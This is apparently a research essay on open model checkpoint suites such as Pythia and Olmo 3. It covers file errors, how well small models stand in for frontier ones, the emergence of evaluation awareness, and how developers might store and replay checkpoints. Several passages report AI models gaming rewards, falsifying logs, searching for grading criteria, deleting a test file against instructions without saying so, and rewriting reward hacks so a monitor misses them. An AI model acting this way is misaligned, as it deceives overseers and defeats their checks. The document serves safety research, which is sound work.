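Pythia 2.8B has a longer history of problems. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) left it out because its checkpoints might not match the published data order. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) reported a statistical test for traces of a particular training order in a model's predictions. For the version supposedly trained on the cleaned data, the test found no trace of that data's order (p = 0.91) but very strong evidence of the *standard* data's order (p = 1.2 × 10⁻⁶⁰),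 which suggests that the model had the wrong label.

*Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining*, an undated post, then tested this by repeating the start of training on both datasets. In every comparison, the standard data gave weights closer to the published ones. The differences were tiny, but a 70M control model came out closer to its published checkpoints with the cleaned data, as expected. The post calls the evidence convincing but not conclusive.

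The post also describes corrupt files in the current release of the standard 2.8B model. In two of the file formats, every step contains the same weights, which are almost identical to those of the finished "cleaned" model. In a third format, each step is a copy of the "cleaned" model at that step. A user who asks for step 1,000 could therefore get a nearly finished model or the wrong version, depending on which format the software loads. If the "cleaned" model did learn from the standard data, someone comparing the two versions in the third format would be comparing a model with itself. The author says EleutherAI is fixing the files and found no obvious problem in the first two uploads.

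These errors still affect research. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, November 2026) studied how attention heads develop during training in four Pythia sizes. For the 2.8B and 12B models, the researchers used only the final checkpoints because they could not establish which training runs the intermediate ones came from. The 12B series had also been missing files, but an EleutherAI contributor replied to the user report *Step 51000 for pythia-12b missing* that they were now in place. Having a file for every step does not show which runs the files came from, so for now the 6.9B model is a safer choice than the 12B for studying training over time.

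Ai2's releases have had smaller faults. Only the last few checkpoints of Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct are available because of a saving problem during RL, according to Ai2's *olmo 3.1 32b instruct* page. In the discussion *Steps stage 1 incomplete weights?*, Ai2 confirmed that the OLMo 2 32B checkpoints for steps 97,000 and 98,000 lacked some of their files. The user who reported this had wanted the end of pretraining and had taken the last entries in the list, which was apparently sorted alphabetically, so 98,000 came after the true last step, 721,901.

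### Checks to run before using a suite

A researcher can catch most of these errors in a day or two, before spending much computing time.

Researchers should record the exact version of each checkpoint they use, because a name such as "step 51000" can point to a different file after the developer uploads a correction. Each upload to Hugging Face has a snapshot hash, a long code that permanently identifies that version. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists the hash for every checkpoint it uses, so others can load the same files. Anyone using Pythia should also record which release they have. According to EleutherAI's *pythia 12b* page, an older suite is still online, in which three of the model sizes used 4 million tokens per step instead of 2 million. The same step label can therefore mean twice as much training in that suite.

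Every checkpoint of a model should have the same number of weight files, which is 29 for OLMo 2 32B. After counting the files, the researcher should hash each file's contents. Two steps with the same hashes contain the same weights, which is how the BLOOM duplicates show up. Comparing hashes between related models also helps, because the third format of Pythia 2.8B looks normal until it is compared with its sister model.

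The number of tokens a checkpoint has seen equals its step number times the tokens per step, provided the batch size stays constant. For Pythia, this gives 143,000 × 2,097,152, or 299.9 billion, which matches the published total. For Olmo 3, the labels in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) imply about 4.2 million tokens per step for the 7B model and 8.4 million for the 32B. At about 50 billion tokens, the 7B model is therefore at step 12,000 and the 32B at step 6,000. If the two are compared at the same step number, the 32B model has seen twice as many tokens.

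*Measure the loss on a fixed sample of text.* Loss should fall quickly at first and then slowly, with values close to the developer's published curve. Ai2 publishes its training logs, and EleutherAI publishes benchmark results by model and step. The measurements must use the same text and settings as the published ones, or at least reproduce the shape of the curve. There is also a simple test for step 0. A model with random weights spreads its predictions almost evenly over its vocabulary of *V* tokens, so its loss should be near

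$$L_0 \approx \ln V$$

Pythia has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so its loss at step 0 should be about 10.8. A much lower loss means the file holds a trained model. A nearly finished model labelled as step 1,000 can be detected the same way, even if small differences in the weights give it a unique hash.

Loss alone would probably not reveal that a developer had swapped two models trained on similar text. Biderman and colleagues found no clear benefit from removing duplicates, so the Pythia versions trained with and without them perform almost alike. If the research depends on the data order, a researcher can test it by comparing the checkpoint's loss on text from the batches just before it with its loss on text from the batches just after. If the order is right, the loss should on average be slightly lower on the earlier batches, which the model has already trained on. The effect may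 be very small, so the test needs many batches.

Researchers who track benchmark scores should also search the training data for the test questions. None of the 41 releases in *What Carries Forward?* met the paper's criterion for reporting overlap between training and test data. A score may jump between two checkpoints simply because the model was trained on the answers in between.

### How far the suites are from the frontier

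No open checkpoint suite is close to the frontier models of late 2026 in ability, and most are probably far smaller. Frontier developers generally do not publish parameter counts, so outsiders cannot calculate exact ratios. A model with a trillion parameters would be about 80 times the size of the largest Pythia model, 31 times the size of Olmo 3 32B and 14 times the size of the 70B models from Apertus and LLM360 that Ettinger and colleagues list as fully open. BLOOM's 176B model is larger than these, but it is several years old and was trained on only a small fraction as much text as Olmo 3.

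A model's size is a poor measure of its ability. On AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, Olmo 3.1 Think 32B scored 78.1%, LLM360's K2-V2 70B scored 70.3% and the first Apertus 70B scored 0.1%. But Ettinger and colleagues compare Olmo mainly with other small models, and the best Olmo model is roughly level with one of them, Qwen 3 32B, an open-weight model from 2025. Olmo beat it on seven of 16 tests and lost on nine, including GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, where Olmo scored 57.5 and Qwen scored 67.3.

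Training cost gives another rough comparison. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that Olmo 3 Think 32B cost $2.75 million to train, assuming $2 per hour for each chip. RAND's figure for GPT-4 is $78 million, about 28 times as much. The two figures may not count the same expenses, but frontier developers have spent far more on training since GPT-4 came out in 2023.

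## Testing whether an open suite can stand in for a frontier model

Olmo 3 is far behind the frontier, but it can still be a good substitute for some questions. Researchers often want to know the order in which things happen during training, or which stage causes a habit. The answer may be the same in a small model as in a large one, or it may be quite different, so a team should test the substitute before deciding that it can manage without checkpoints of its own model.

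### A test in five steps

| Step | Question | If the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does the phenomenon occur in the suite's final model? | Try a few late checkpoints, then another suite |
| 2 | Did the developer release checkpoints from the training stage that matters? | The suite cannot answer the question |
| 3 | Are those checkpoints close enough together? | Ask a coarser question, or retrain the missing stretch |
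| 4 | Does the result hold across the available sizes and families? | Treat it as a fact about one model |
| 5 | Does it predict something the team can check on the frontier model's final version, or on a few retained checkpoints? | It remains a guess about the frontier model |

The first three steps require no training and can rule out a suite within a day or so. Step 1 needs enough samples to catch rare behaviours. If a model shows a behaviour in 1% of its responses, a sample of 100 responses will miss it 37% of the time, and a sample of 300 will miss it 5% of the time. Checking only the final model can also be misleading. The released o3 almost never falsified logs, although a late training checkpoint usually did.

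In step 4, comparing models of several sizes from one family shows whether an effect grows or shrinks with scale, because these models usually share their data and design. An effect that shrinks steadily from 1 billion to 32 billion parameters may be absent at the frontier, even if every model in the suite shows it. Comparing families shows whether the effect depends on one developer's choice of data and design.

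For step 5, the team should write down a prediction that could turn out wrong before looking at the frontier model. Suppose a habit becomes more common in one stage of the suite's post-training, less common in the next and more common in the last. The team could predict the same pattern in the frontier model, and could check all three changes if it has kept that model's base version and one checkpoint per stage. If each change were equally likely to go either way, a guess would get all three right only one time in eight.

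### Circuits and skills that form in a similar order

The evidence for substitution is best for simple language tasks. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) looked for circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They defined a circuit as the smallest part of a model that achieves at least 80% of the whole model's performance on a task, and searched for it among at most 5% of the model's connections. In one of their four tasks, the model reads that John and Mary went to a shop and John gave a drink to someone, and has to name Mary as the recipient.

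The heads that copy the right name into the answer appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens of training, depending on the model. Induction heads mostly appeared soon after 2 billion. Individual heads sometimes changed roles. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head began copying names after 4 billion tokens and stopped at 30 billion, when other heads took over. But the algorithm hardly changed, and its main steps were the same in the larger models. A researcher who finds such a circuit in Pythia can therefore look for the same steps in a bigger model, though different heads may carry them out.

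Tigges and colleagues chose tasks that even small models can learn, and they warn that harder tasks may allow more than one solution. They also studied only one family of models. Even within that family, the 6.9B and 12B models learned the name task more slowly than the mid-sized ones, so extrapolating from the smaller models would have given the wrong forecast for the largest.

*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* covers more families, with 1,418 checkpoints from models of 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Two of the architectures are not transformers. In all the models, predictions first followed how common each word is, then which words tend to follow one another, then longer and longer sequences. These statistics and a measure of similarity in meaning explained up to 98% of the variation in the probabilities the models gave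 to words. The researchers also trained 18 models of three architectures on the same text in the same order. From step 80 on, their predictions correlated at 0.93 or higher, even between architectures.

This agreement is impressive, but pretraining trains models to predict words, so different models are most likely to agree on that task. Liu and colleagues found that four model families learned skills in a similar order, which is closer to what most teams want to know, though the result depended on the definition of a learned skill.

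Checking a result on a second model family can take only a few checkpoints. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier, 2026) used OLMo 2 7B's activations to predict the brain activity of people listening to an audiobook. At some point in training, the predictions abruptly became better for the left half of the brain than for the right. This happened at about the time the model learned grammar and did not follow its progress in arithmetic. The study used only ten checkpoints, and ten from each of two Pythia models gave the same result. Pythia 6.9B is the more reliable check because of the file errors in Pythia 2.8B.

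### Results that change with size

The task with John and Mary also shows how a substitute can mislead. Gupta and colleagues disabled the heads that retrieve the right name in six Pythia models and measured how much the rest of each network compensated. Their score was the difference between the logits for the right and wrong names. For a fair comparison, they compared the models at the point where the disabled heads had contributed 0.5 to this score.

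In the 410-million-parameter model, the other components more than made up for the loss, raising the score by 0.05. In the 12B model, about 0.38 of the 0.5 loss remained. Part of the reason is that small models contain heads that strongly suppress the predicted name. When the retrieval heads stop working, these heads suppress it less, which hides the damage. This suppression was about 25% of the normal score in the 410M model and 5% in the 12B model. Gupta and colleagues found the same overall trend in OPT, another model family.

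Someone who had studied only the small models would have concluded that the retrieval heads hardly matter. So the effect of disabling a circuit may not carry over to larger models even when the circuit's general design does. This is a serious problem for safety research, which often tests an explanation by suppressing something inside the model, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Very small models can also distort a trend. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) studied five sizes of Pythia. The 70M model got only 30% to 67% of answers right on a task where the four larger models reached at least 92.9%, and several of its internal measurements also differed from theirs. It makes sense to leave out any model that cannot do the task, since its circuits may not be informative.

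The length of training also matters. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) tracked how consistently OLMo 2 1B used the same components for different examples of a task. Consistency was highest within the first 32 billion tokens and declined over the rest of pretraining. Pythia's training ended at 300 billion tokens, so its circuits may be more consistent across examples than those of a model trained on many trillions.

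Xu compared Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE and found that attention sinks first appeared in the middle layers of all three models and were absent from the first two layers at every checkpoint. But the sinks spread more abruptly in OLMo 1B than in Pythia, which Xu attributes to the training data. The two models' architectures also differ in detail, so this comparison can't separate the effect of the data from that of the architecture.

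### Differences in post-training

Post-training varies more between developers than pretraining does, and they publish less about it. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models which learned to cheat on coding tasks during RL also began to misbehave in unrelated situations. Golechha, Black and Bloom tried to reproduce this at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) with two sizes each of Olmo 3 and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss (*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, 2026).

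The researchers told two Olmo models and two gpt-oss models about possible cheats, either in the prompt or by fine-tuning them on about 70,000 invented documents. They then ran RL on coding problems where the cheats worked. With the cheats in the prompt, all four models learned to cheat in most settings. With the documents alone, only the Olmo models learned to cheat.

The wider misbehaviour was much less consistent. In a test that let the model frame a colleague, one Olmo 7B run did so 65% of the time and another, with a different random seed, did so 39% of the time. On the other tests, the same runs misbehaved in at most 10% of cases. Before any RL, the documents alone raised the average misalignment score of the larger model in each family but not of the smaller one. MacDiarmid and colleagues had found no such increase in their model.

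Golechha and colleagues did not know the details of Anthropic's post-training or RL tasks, so they could not tell whether their results differed from Anthropic's because of the models, the tasks or the training method. When a frontier developer keeps its training details secret, a failure to reproduce its result on an open suite is only weak evidence that the result is wrong.

RL results can depend heavily on the starting model even when the method is public. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews experiments in which random rewards raised the open-weight model Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on a mathematics benchmark by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. With random rewards, Llama and OLMo 2 improved little or got worse. One explanation is that Qwen had already seen the test. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could complete 54.6% of them from memory, compared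 with 3.8% for a Llama model. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports a similar split between models when the rewards were wrong instead of random.

The choice of OLMo 2 checkpoint also affects the outcome, and a further experiment by Mao and colleagues shows that the starting weights are responsible. They took one checkpoint from the end of pretraining and another from slightly later, and trained both on the same written attempts and random rewards. The later checkpoint gained more on average, and its results varied more. A team that uses an open suite to study RL should therefore repeat the experiment from several checkpoints and on at least one other model family.

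### Forecasting when an ability will appear

Sometimes researchers can answer only part of a question with a public suite. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) studied whether researchers can use a change inside a model to predict that an ability is about to appear. The ability was induction, which means continuing a repeated pattern. An induction head uses information about which token came before each earlier token, and a previous-token head supplies it. If previous-token heads form first, they could serve as a warning.

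Howe measured induction by how much a model's loss falls when a random sequence appears a second time. A drop of 2 nats (natural-logarithm units of loss) counted as having the ability. With a drop of that size, the model typically gives the right token about seven times the probability it gave the first time. A previous-token score of at least 0.10 counted as the warning.

| Family | Last checkpoint before induction | Previous-token score there | Copying advantage there | First checkpoint with induction |
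|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 1.07 billion tokens | 0.37 | 0.02 nats | 2.1 billion tokens |
| OLMo | 8 billion | 0.43 | 0.71 nats | 12 billion |
| OLMo 2 | 1 billion | 0.22 | −0.14 nats | 21 billion |

The previous-token head came first in all three families, so the order passes step 4. The dates differ widely. This is unsurprising because earlier work cited by Howe links the timing of induction to batch size and the length of the training texts, among other things.

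Howe also wanted to forecast when induction would appear in a particular run, but the public models did not help. All five Pythia models in the study, with 70 to 410 million parameters, changed at the same checkpoint, and Howe had only one run of each configuration. PolyPythias has ten runs per size but no checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000, a gap of almost a factor of two. In the runs that Howe later trained, the slowest took only 1.31 times as long as the fastest. With so small a spread, induction could easily appear within that gap in all ten runs. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) reports that previous-token heads also appeared at roughly the same checkpoints in every run of the smallest Pythia model.

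Howe therefore trained 30 new two-layer models on an artificial language, varying only the random seed. Induction appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The runs reached induction in almost exactly the order in which their previous-token heads formed, with a rank correlation of 0.977. The formation of the head gave a median warning of 975 steps, or about 15% of the run. A rule based on the training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave a median warning of only 50 steps, so it was detecting the change as it happened.

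A forecasting rule must also avoid predicting an ability that a model will not learn. Howe trained 15 more models that could not learn induction, ten because their data contained no repetition and five because they had only one layer. The rule gave no false alarms on these models. Howe then held the rule fixed and tested it on new models, using a forecast interval 300 steps wide. The interval contained the step at which induction appeared in all ten runs of a wider model and in nine of ten runs with a new language.

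Two further experiments broke the rule. In a language where previous-token heads were useful for their own sake, all ten models that could not learn induction set off false alarms. Howe fixed this by requiring early signs of copying in the model's behaviour as well. Halving the learning rate or the batch size also stretched the delay between warning and induction to about 2.3 times its length. A fixed number of steps no longer worked, but a proportion did:

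$$t_{\text{induction}}\approx 1.19\times t_{\text{warning}}$$

If the warning comes at step 5,000, for example, induction should appear at about step 5,950. Howe allowed a range of 1.11 to 1.36 times the warning time, or steps 5,550 to 6,800 in this example. In a final test with a new learning rate, induction appeared within the allowed range in all five runs.

The testing was unusually careful, since Howe fixed the rules and predictions in advance and reported the predictions that failed. But it covers only one ability, which has a known precursor, and the timing results come from tiny models that Howe trained on a single consumer graphics card. Nobody knows of a precursor for most worrying abilities. A frontier developer has only one run of its model, and no versions in which the ability cannot form, so it cannot measure how often a warning would be false. It could reasonably use the order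 of the two mechanisms as a prediction to check on a few early checkpoints, but not the factor of 1.19 until someone has tested it on much larger models.

### Evaluation awareness in Olmo 3

Evaluation awareness is a harder case because it depends on post-training. A team might want to know which stage makes a model more likely to state that it is being tested.

Olmo 3 passes step 1, at least on requests for harmful help. The interpretability company Goodfire and AISI found that models made such statements in about 3% to 6% of responses to safety tests. Olmo 3.1 32B Think did so nearly twice as often as Olmo 3 32B Think. This comparison is close to a controlled experiment because the two models had the same base, SFT, DPO and RL data, and the newer one just had about three more weeks of RL.

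The result depends on the test, though. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) used 1,000 prompts from a test of honesty. An AI judge found some sign of evaluation awareness in 6.1% of the 32B model's responses, but rated nearly all of these signs weak or ambiguous. Only about 4 of 3,000 responses showed clearer signs.

Ai2 released checkpoints from every stage, so Olmo 3 also passes step 2. In June 2026, researchers used these checkpoints to trace where the statements about being tested came from. They gave each checkpoint the same 444 harmful requests eight times and had a model check the written reasoning for such statements. The rate was about 1% at the end of pretraining and much higher during SFT. It fell sharply after DPO, then rose again during RL. Over ten RL checkpoints, from step 50 to step 2,300, it grew by a factor of about 1.5 on average,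 and by 2 to 2.5 on the most realistic of the five sets of requests.

Ten checkpoints are enough to show a rise during RL, but other parts of the series have too few for step 3. The last pretraining checkpoint in the study made such remarks in 1% of responses, while the finished base model already made them in about 15%. A reader ran the public code on the checkpoints in between and traced most of this jump to the short stage of training on long documents. DPO has only one released checkpoint, which isn't enough to show whether the fall was gradual.

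The training data explain the effect of SFT fairly well. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the example answers, and 21% of its answers to a set of safety prompts contained remarks about being tested. DPO is harder to explain. For the same prompts, such remarks appeared in 8% of the preferred answers and 1.6% of the rejected ones. (These figures come from the data for the 7B model.) The researchers suggested that the rate fell because 8% is lower than 21%, but DPO trains on the contrast between the two answers. In a very simple model, where each answer either contains a remark or doesn't, the rate changes from *p* to *p′* as follows:

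$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'}=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}+\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{a(1-b)}{b(1-a)}$$

Here *a* is the share of preferred answers with a remark, *b* is the share of rejected answers with one, and *β* sets how strongly training holds the model near its starting point. With *a* = 0.08 and *b* = 0.016, the last term is positive, so the remarks should have become more common. Some other difference between real preferred and rejected answers may have pushed the rate down. The cause of the fall is still unknown, even though the data, code and checkpoints are all public.

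The results begin to diverge in step 4. Heidari and colleagues measured both sizes of Olmo 3 at four stages, and the table shows the share of responses with any sign of evaluation awareness.

| Model | Base | After SFT | After DPO | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 3.2% |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.9% | 3.4% | 3.8% | 6.1% |

SFT raised the rate in both models. The rise during RL is clear only in the 32B model. DPO did not lower the rate in that model, although the June study found a sharp fall in a 32B model. The two studies used different prompts and judging rules, which may explain the conflict. So far, both studies support only two findings: the rate rises after SFT, and it rises during RL at 32B.

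Testing a second model family would help, and Apertus 1.5 8B is a good candidate because it went through RL before preference training. Measuring it at each stage would show whether the effect of RL depends on the training that came before it.

### What the agreement with o3 supports

OpenAI's results give a partial answer to step 5. Stated evaluation awareness also rose about tenfold in o3 during RL, and OpenAI reports that metagaming, the broader habit, increased in more recent RL runs too. Because the increase appears in models from two developers with very different data and scale, it is less likely to be specific to one training recipe. This supports using Olmo 3 to study how RL makes a model more likely to mention tests, and to try ways of preventing it.

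However, OpenAI published its results in March 2026, three months before the tracing of Olmo 3, so the comparison did not test a prediction made in advance. A developer could run a proper test on its next model by keeping the checkpoints from the end of SFT, preference training and RL, then checking whether the rate falls during preference training and rises during RL. Predicting only the rise during RL would be a weaker test, because o3 has already shown one.

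The two studies may also have measured somewhat different things. In some of the remarks in its reasoning, Olmo 3 suspected that a *user* was testing its limits with a harmful request. In the o3 tests, which mostly gave the model a task and an opportunity to misbehave, a remark meant that o3 suspected an alignment test. A model could become more suspicious of users without becoming better at spotting its developer's tests.

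Olmo 3 can't be used to study how later safety training affects metagaming, because its reasoning branch ends with RL, so the suite fails at step 2 for that question. In o3, metagaming fell in some tests and rose in others after the RL stage.

Unstated evaluation awareness is another gap. Heidari and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to tell evaluation prompts from ordinary ones using a model's activations. It worked to some extent even on the base models, improved after SFT and then changed little. For individual prompts, its score was almost unrelated to whether the model mentioned a test, with a correlation below 0.19 in all six models. The evaluation prompts came from benchmarks and the ordinary ones from real conversations, so the probe may partly have detected differences in style. Still, what a model writes is clearly a poor guide to what it represents internally.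 *Where we are on evaluation awareness* cites Anthropic's Mythos as a model that acted on such awareness without any trace in its written reasoning.

The biggest open question is how much awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour. Olmo 3 refused somewhat more often in responses that mentioned a test than in other responses to the same question. This gap tended to grow during RL, though it varied a lot. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarizes conflicting results from other models. In one set of experiments, adding or removing remarks about being tested changed how often models took covert actions. In another, it had at most a small effect on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. Steering the internal signal of this awareness has made some models safer and others less safe. Because models vary so much, a developer will have to experiment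 on its own model to learn whether it behaves well only when it expects a test. To find out whether RL made this worse, the developer will also need a checkpoint from before RL began.

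## Storing fewer checkpoints without losing the result

Some questions can only be answered with checkpoints of the developer's own model. But a full history like Pythia's would leave 154 runnable copies of a frontier model in storage, most of them from the later part of training, when the weights would be most valuable to a thief. A developer can store far fewer by measuring the model during training and keeping the results, saving weights only at chosen moments, retraining a missing stretch when someone needs it, or keeping the full history only for a smaller model.

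### Measuring the model during training

Training software already writes checkpoints for crash recovery, and a team can run its evaluations on each one before the software deletes it. A run of 143,000 steps that saves every 500 steps would yield 286 measurements of each skill, almost twice as many as Pythia's schedule, with no extra weights in long-term storage. Published results rarely include measurements from throughout training. For example, the evaluations in Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5 come from the final snapshot unless marked otherwise.

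Teams can track a model's internals in the same way. Claude Mythos Preview's *System Card* (2026) describes how Anthropic monitored sparse autoencoder features during the model's post-training. Anthropic chose concepts to watch for, including deception, distress and reward hacking (earning a high score in a way the developers did not intend), and found features that represented them. It periodically sampled transcripts from training and recorded each feature's highest activation in each transcript. Software flagged a transcript if any of these values fell in the top 1% of a reference set. Claude grouped the flagged transcripts and removed uninteresting groups, such as those where the model was only reading about deception. People reviewed the most worrying ones.

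In one flagged transcript, a feature for "strategic manipulation" became active while the model searched the file system for information about how the task would be scored. The model eventually found the grading criteria. Researchers can log such cases to see when this behavior becomes more common.

However, the log covers only what the team chose to measure and had the tools to detect. In another transcript, the model deleted a test file despite instructions not to modify test files, and did not mention this in its report. On about 10% of the tokens, a tool that translates activations into words found signs that the model was considering how a grader would react. The autoencoder showed nothing about graders, perhaps because it was too small to have learned such a feature.

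Monitors that read transcripts have gaps too. Anthropic tested its RL monitoring on a varied set of realistic reward hacks (*Alignment Risk Update*, 2026). The monitoring caught about 90% of them often enough to raise a severe alert. It was unreliable in cases where the model did only the graded part of a task, and in one where the model stated a wrong answer so confidently that the grader accepted it. Anthropic also let Mythos Preview rewrite transcripts of hacks that the monitor had reliably caught. With repeated attempts and access to the monitor's reasoning, the model got about 40% of these hacks below the alert threshold.

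Some problems involve things nobody was measuring. The same update reports that a technical error gave the code that assigns rewards access to the model's chain of thought in about 8% of RL episodes. Anthropic does not know how much this affected the model's reasoning. The most direct test would be to repeat RL without the error, which requires the checkpoint from just before RL.

A team can reduce this weakness by keeping raw material, such as RL transcripts, as well as scores. In *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026) used the fine-tuning examples and preference pairs to explain part of the change in Olmo 3's remarks about being tested. They could not do the same for RL because Ai2 had not released the model's answers from that stage.

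Another option is to store activations on a fixed set of prompts. One layer's activations for 1,000 prompts of 500 tokens each, with 8,192 numbers per token at 2 bytes per number, would take 8.2 gigabytes per checkpoint. The weights of a trillion-parameter model take 2 terabytes. Researchers could later apply a new probe to the stored activations, but they could not try a new prompt, suppress a feature or train the model further. The transcripts would still need protection, because a competitor could train another model on them.

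### Choosing when to save

A team should first keep the checkpoint from the end of each training stage, since those few files show which stage produced a behavior. Within a stage, the team can save checkpoints at step counts that grow by a constant ratio, such as 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000, which narrows down when a change happened to within that ratio. Both rules fix the save points in advance and can miss unexpected changes, so the team can also save a checkpoint when a monitored metric shifts.

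A monitor usually detects a change only after it has begun, but researchers need a checkpoint from before the change for comparison, which they can take from the recovery files. If the software keeps the last ten saves at intervals of 500 steps, the oldest is 4,500 to 5,000 steps old, and the team can mark it as permanent before the software deletes it. This works only if the monitor detects the change within that many steps of its start. For the few abilities with a known precursor, such as induction, the precursor can serve as an earlier trigger for keeping a checkpoint.

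The cheapest signals are the training loss and the size of each weight update, which training software can easily log. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, used both to decide which steps to check when a client pays an untrusted company to fine-tune a model. Each step *i* receives a score:

$$a_i=\frac{|d_i-m_d|}{b_d}+\frac{|u_i-m_u|}{b_u}$$

Here *d* is the change in loss since the previous step and *u* is the size of the update. For each signal, *m* is the median and *b* is 1.4826 times the median distance from *m*. *b* roughly equals the standard deviation for normally distributed data, but a few extreme steps hardly affect it. If the loss typically changes by 0.010 and the median distance from that value is 0.004, a change of 0.040 adds about 5 to the score. A trigger that runs during training would have to calculate the medians from recent steps, because later steps have not happened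 yet.

Xia and colleagues tested the score on fine-tuning runs of a 7B model in which they had tampered with some steps. The highest-scoring group contained 9 of the 15 steps with an altered learning rate, but only 1 of the 15 where they had skipped the weight update. A habit such as flattery might affect the loss just as little. It therefore makes sense to add triggers to a fixed schedule, including ones based on evaluations and feature monitors.

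The team should also cap the number of triggered saves, because a noisy monitor could trigger enough of them to recreate the large archive the plan was meant to avoid. When an unusually high reading triggers a save, the reading is often high partly by chance, so researchers should measure that checkpoint again with new samples before relying on it.

### Retraining a missing stretch

If a team needs a checkpoint it did not keep, it can restore an earlier one and train forward again. An exact replay, in which every weight ends up with the same bits as before, requires much more than the earlier checkpoint's weights.

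| What to keep | Why the replay needs it |
|---|---|
| Weights and optimizer state | Both determine the next update |
| Step count and position in the learning-rate schedule | They set the size of the update |
| State of the random-number generators | Training may use random choices at each step |
| Order of the data and current position in it | Each step must use the same examples |
| Software versions, type of chip and arrangement of machines | They affect how the computer rounds its sums |

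Computers round numbers to a limited precision, so the order of addition can change a sum. With three significant digits, (1 − 1) + 0.0001 gives 0.0001, but 1 + (−1 + 0.0001) gives 0 because the sum in brackets rounds to −1. A training step contains an enormous number of sums, and chips working in parallel may add the terms in a different order each time. *DASH* (2026), a paper on faster deterministic training, reports that gradients from repeated, identical backward passes differed by around 0.0001 with ordinary attention code and did not differ with deterministic code.

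Exact replay is possible on real language models. Xia and colleagues replayed 2,100 steps of fine-tuning on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and matched every bit, though they trained only a small set of added weights. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) pretrained a small model so that anyone can replay any single step, even on a different kind of chip. They fixed the order of every sum, calculated each random number from a seed and a position, and defined the data as one sequence that does not depend on the number of machines. In ordinary training software, a replay on a smaller cluster may put different examples in each batch.

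These measures made training about five times slower than optimized PyTorch, the standard software. A frontier developer replaying its own run on the same type of chip needs fewer of them. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes deterministic code for training the model with minimal loss of speed. The developer must decide to use such code before the run begins, and must still have compatible chips and software when someone wants a replay.

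RL is harder to reproduce because the model generates its own training data. A single different token can change the rest of an answer, its reward and every later update. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) lists what a team must record to reproduce a model's output, including the other requests that the chips processed at the same time, because batch size can affect rounding. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), code that removes this effect initially reduced throughput by about 61.5%. A later version reduced it by about 34%, and its developers helped extend the method to fully reproducible RL. A team can instead store the original answers and rewards and replay only the weight updates, which takes less compute.

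### How far an inexact replay drifts

Small rounding differences during training can produce a different model. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) repeated the pretraining of a public 1-billion-parameter model twice, using the same initial weights and the same data in the same order. They then gave the original and both reruns the same safety training. For 3,212 jailbreak prompts (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), they measured how often each model failed to refuse and correlated these rates between models.

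| What the two models share | Correlation |
|---|---|
| One pretraining run, with different orders of post-training data | 0.985 |
| Starting weights and data order, in separate pretraining runs | 0.844 |
| Only the data, in separate pretraining runs | 0.814 |

Repeating pretraining from the same seed gave little more agreement than using a new seed. The two reruns used the same hardware and correlated at only 0.851 with each other, so the change in hardware was not the main cause of the low agreement. Unless the replay is exact, a team that retrains from the start should expect a related model with different weak points.

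A replay from a late checkpoint has less time to drift from the original run, but even small differences late in training can matter. Chang and colleagues cite earlier work in which branches of one pretraining run differed only in their last 1% of tokens but still showed different refusal behavior after identical post-training.

In the first row of the table, post-training the same base model again gave nearly the same pattern of refusals, even with the examples in a different order, which is encouraging for anyone who keeps the base model. The agreement was weaker in finer detail, as the most effective of 91 jailbreak templates was the same for both models in only 67% of cases. The post-training included supervised fine-tuning and preference training but no RL, and reruns with RL may well diverge more.

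A team can check a replay by running it to the next saved checkpoint and comparing the result with the saved file. It can also store hashes of the training state at many more steps, since a hash takes almost no space and cannot be run as a model. Donaghy and colleagues hashed every step, which added about 6 seconds per step. If the hashes differ, the team can compare the replay with measurements from the original run to see whether it at least behaves similarly.

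### Two reruns of Olmo 3's fine-tuning

Bharadwaj and Kirk found that Olmo 3 32B's remarks about being tested were already common in Ai2's published SFT checkpoints. To see how these remarks emerged earlier in training, cbai-eval-awareness reran the first 100 steps of SFT, saving a checkpoint every 25 steps. The five checkpoints take up about 320 gigabytes at 2 bytes per weight.

Replaying training is easiest from the beginning of a stage. A stage usually starts with an empty optimizer, so the replay needs no saved optimizer state, and Ai2 had published the starting weights, the code and the data in training order. A frontier developer that keeps its stage-end checkpoints and data can do the same. The group's page includes no comparison with Ai2's own run, so the files may not match the exact weights that Ai2's model passed through. It is safest to treat them as evidence of how this recipe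 behaves early in fine-tuning.

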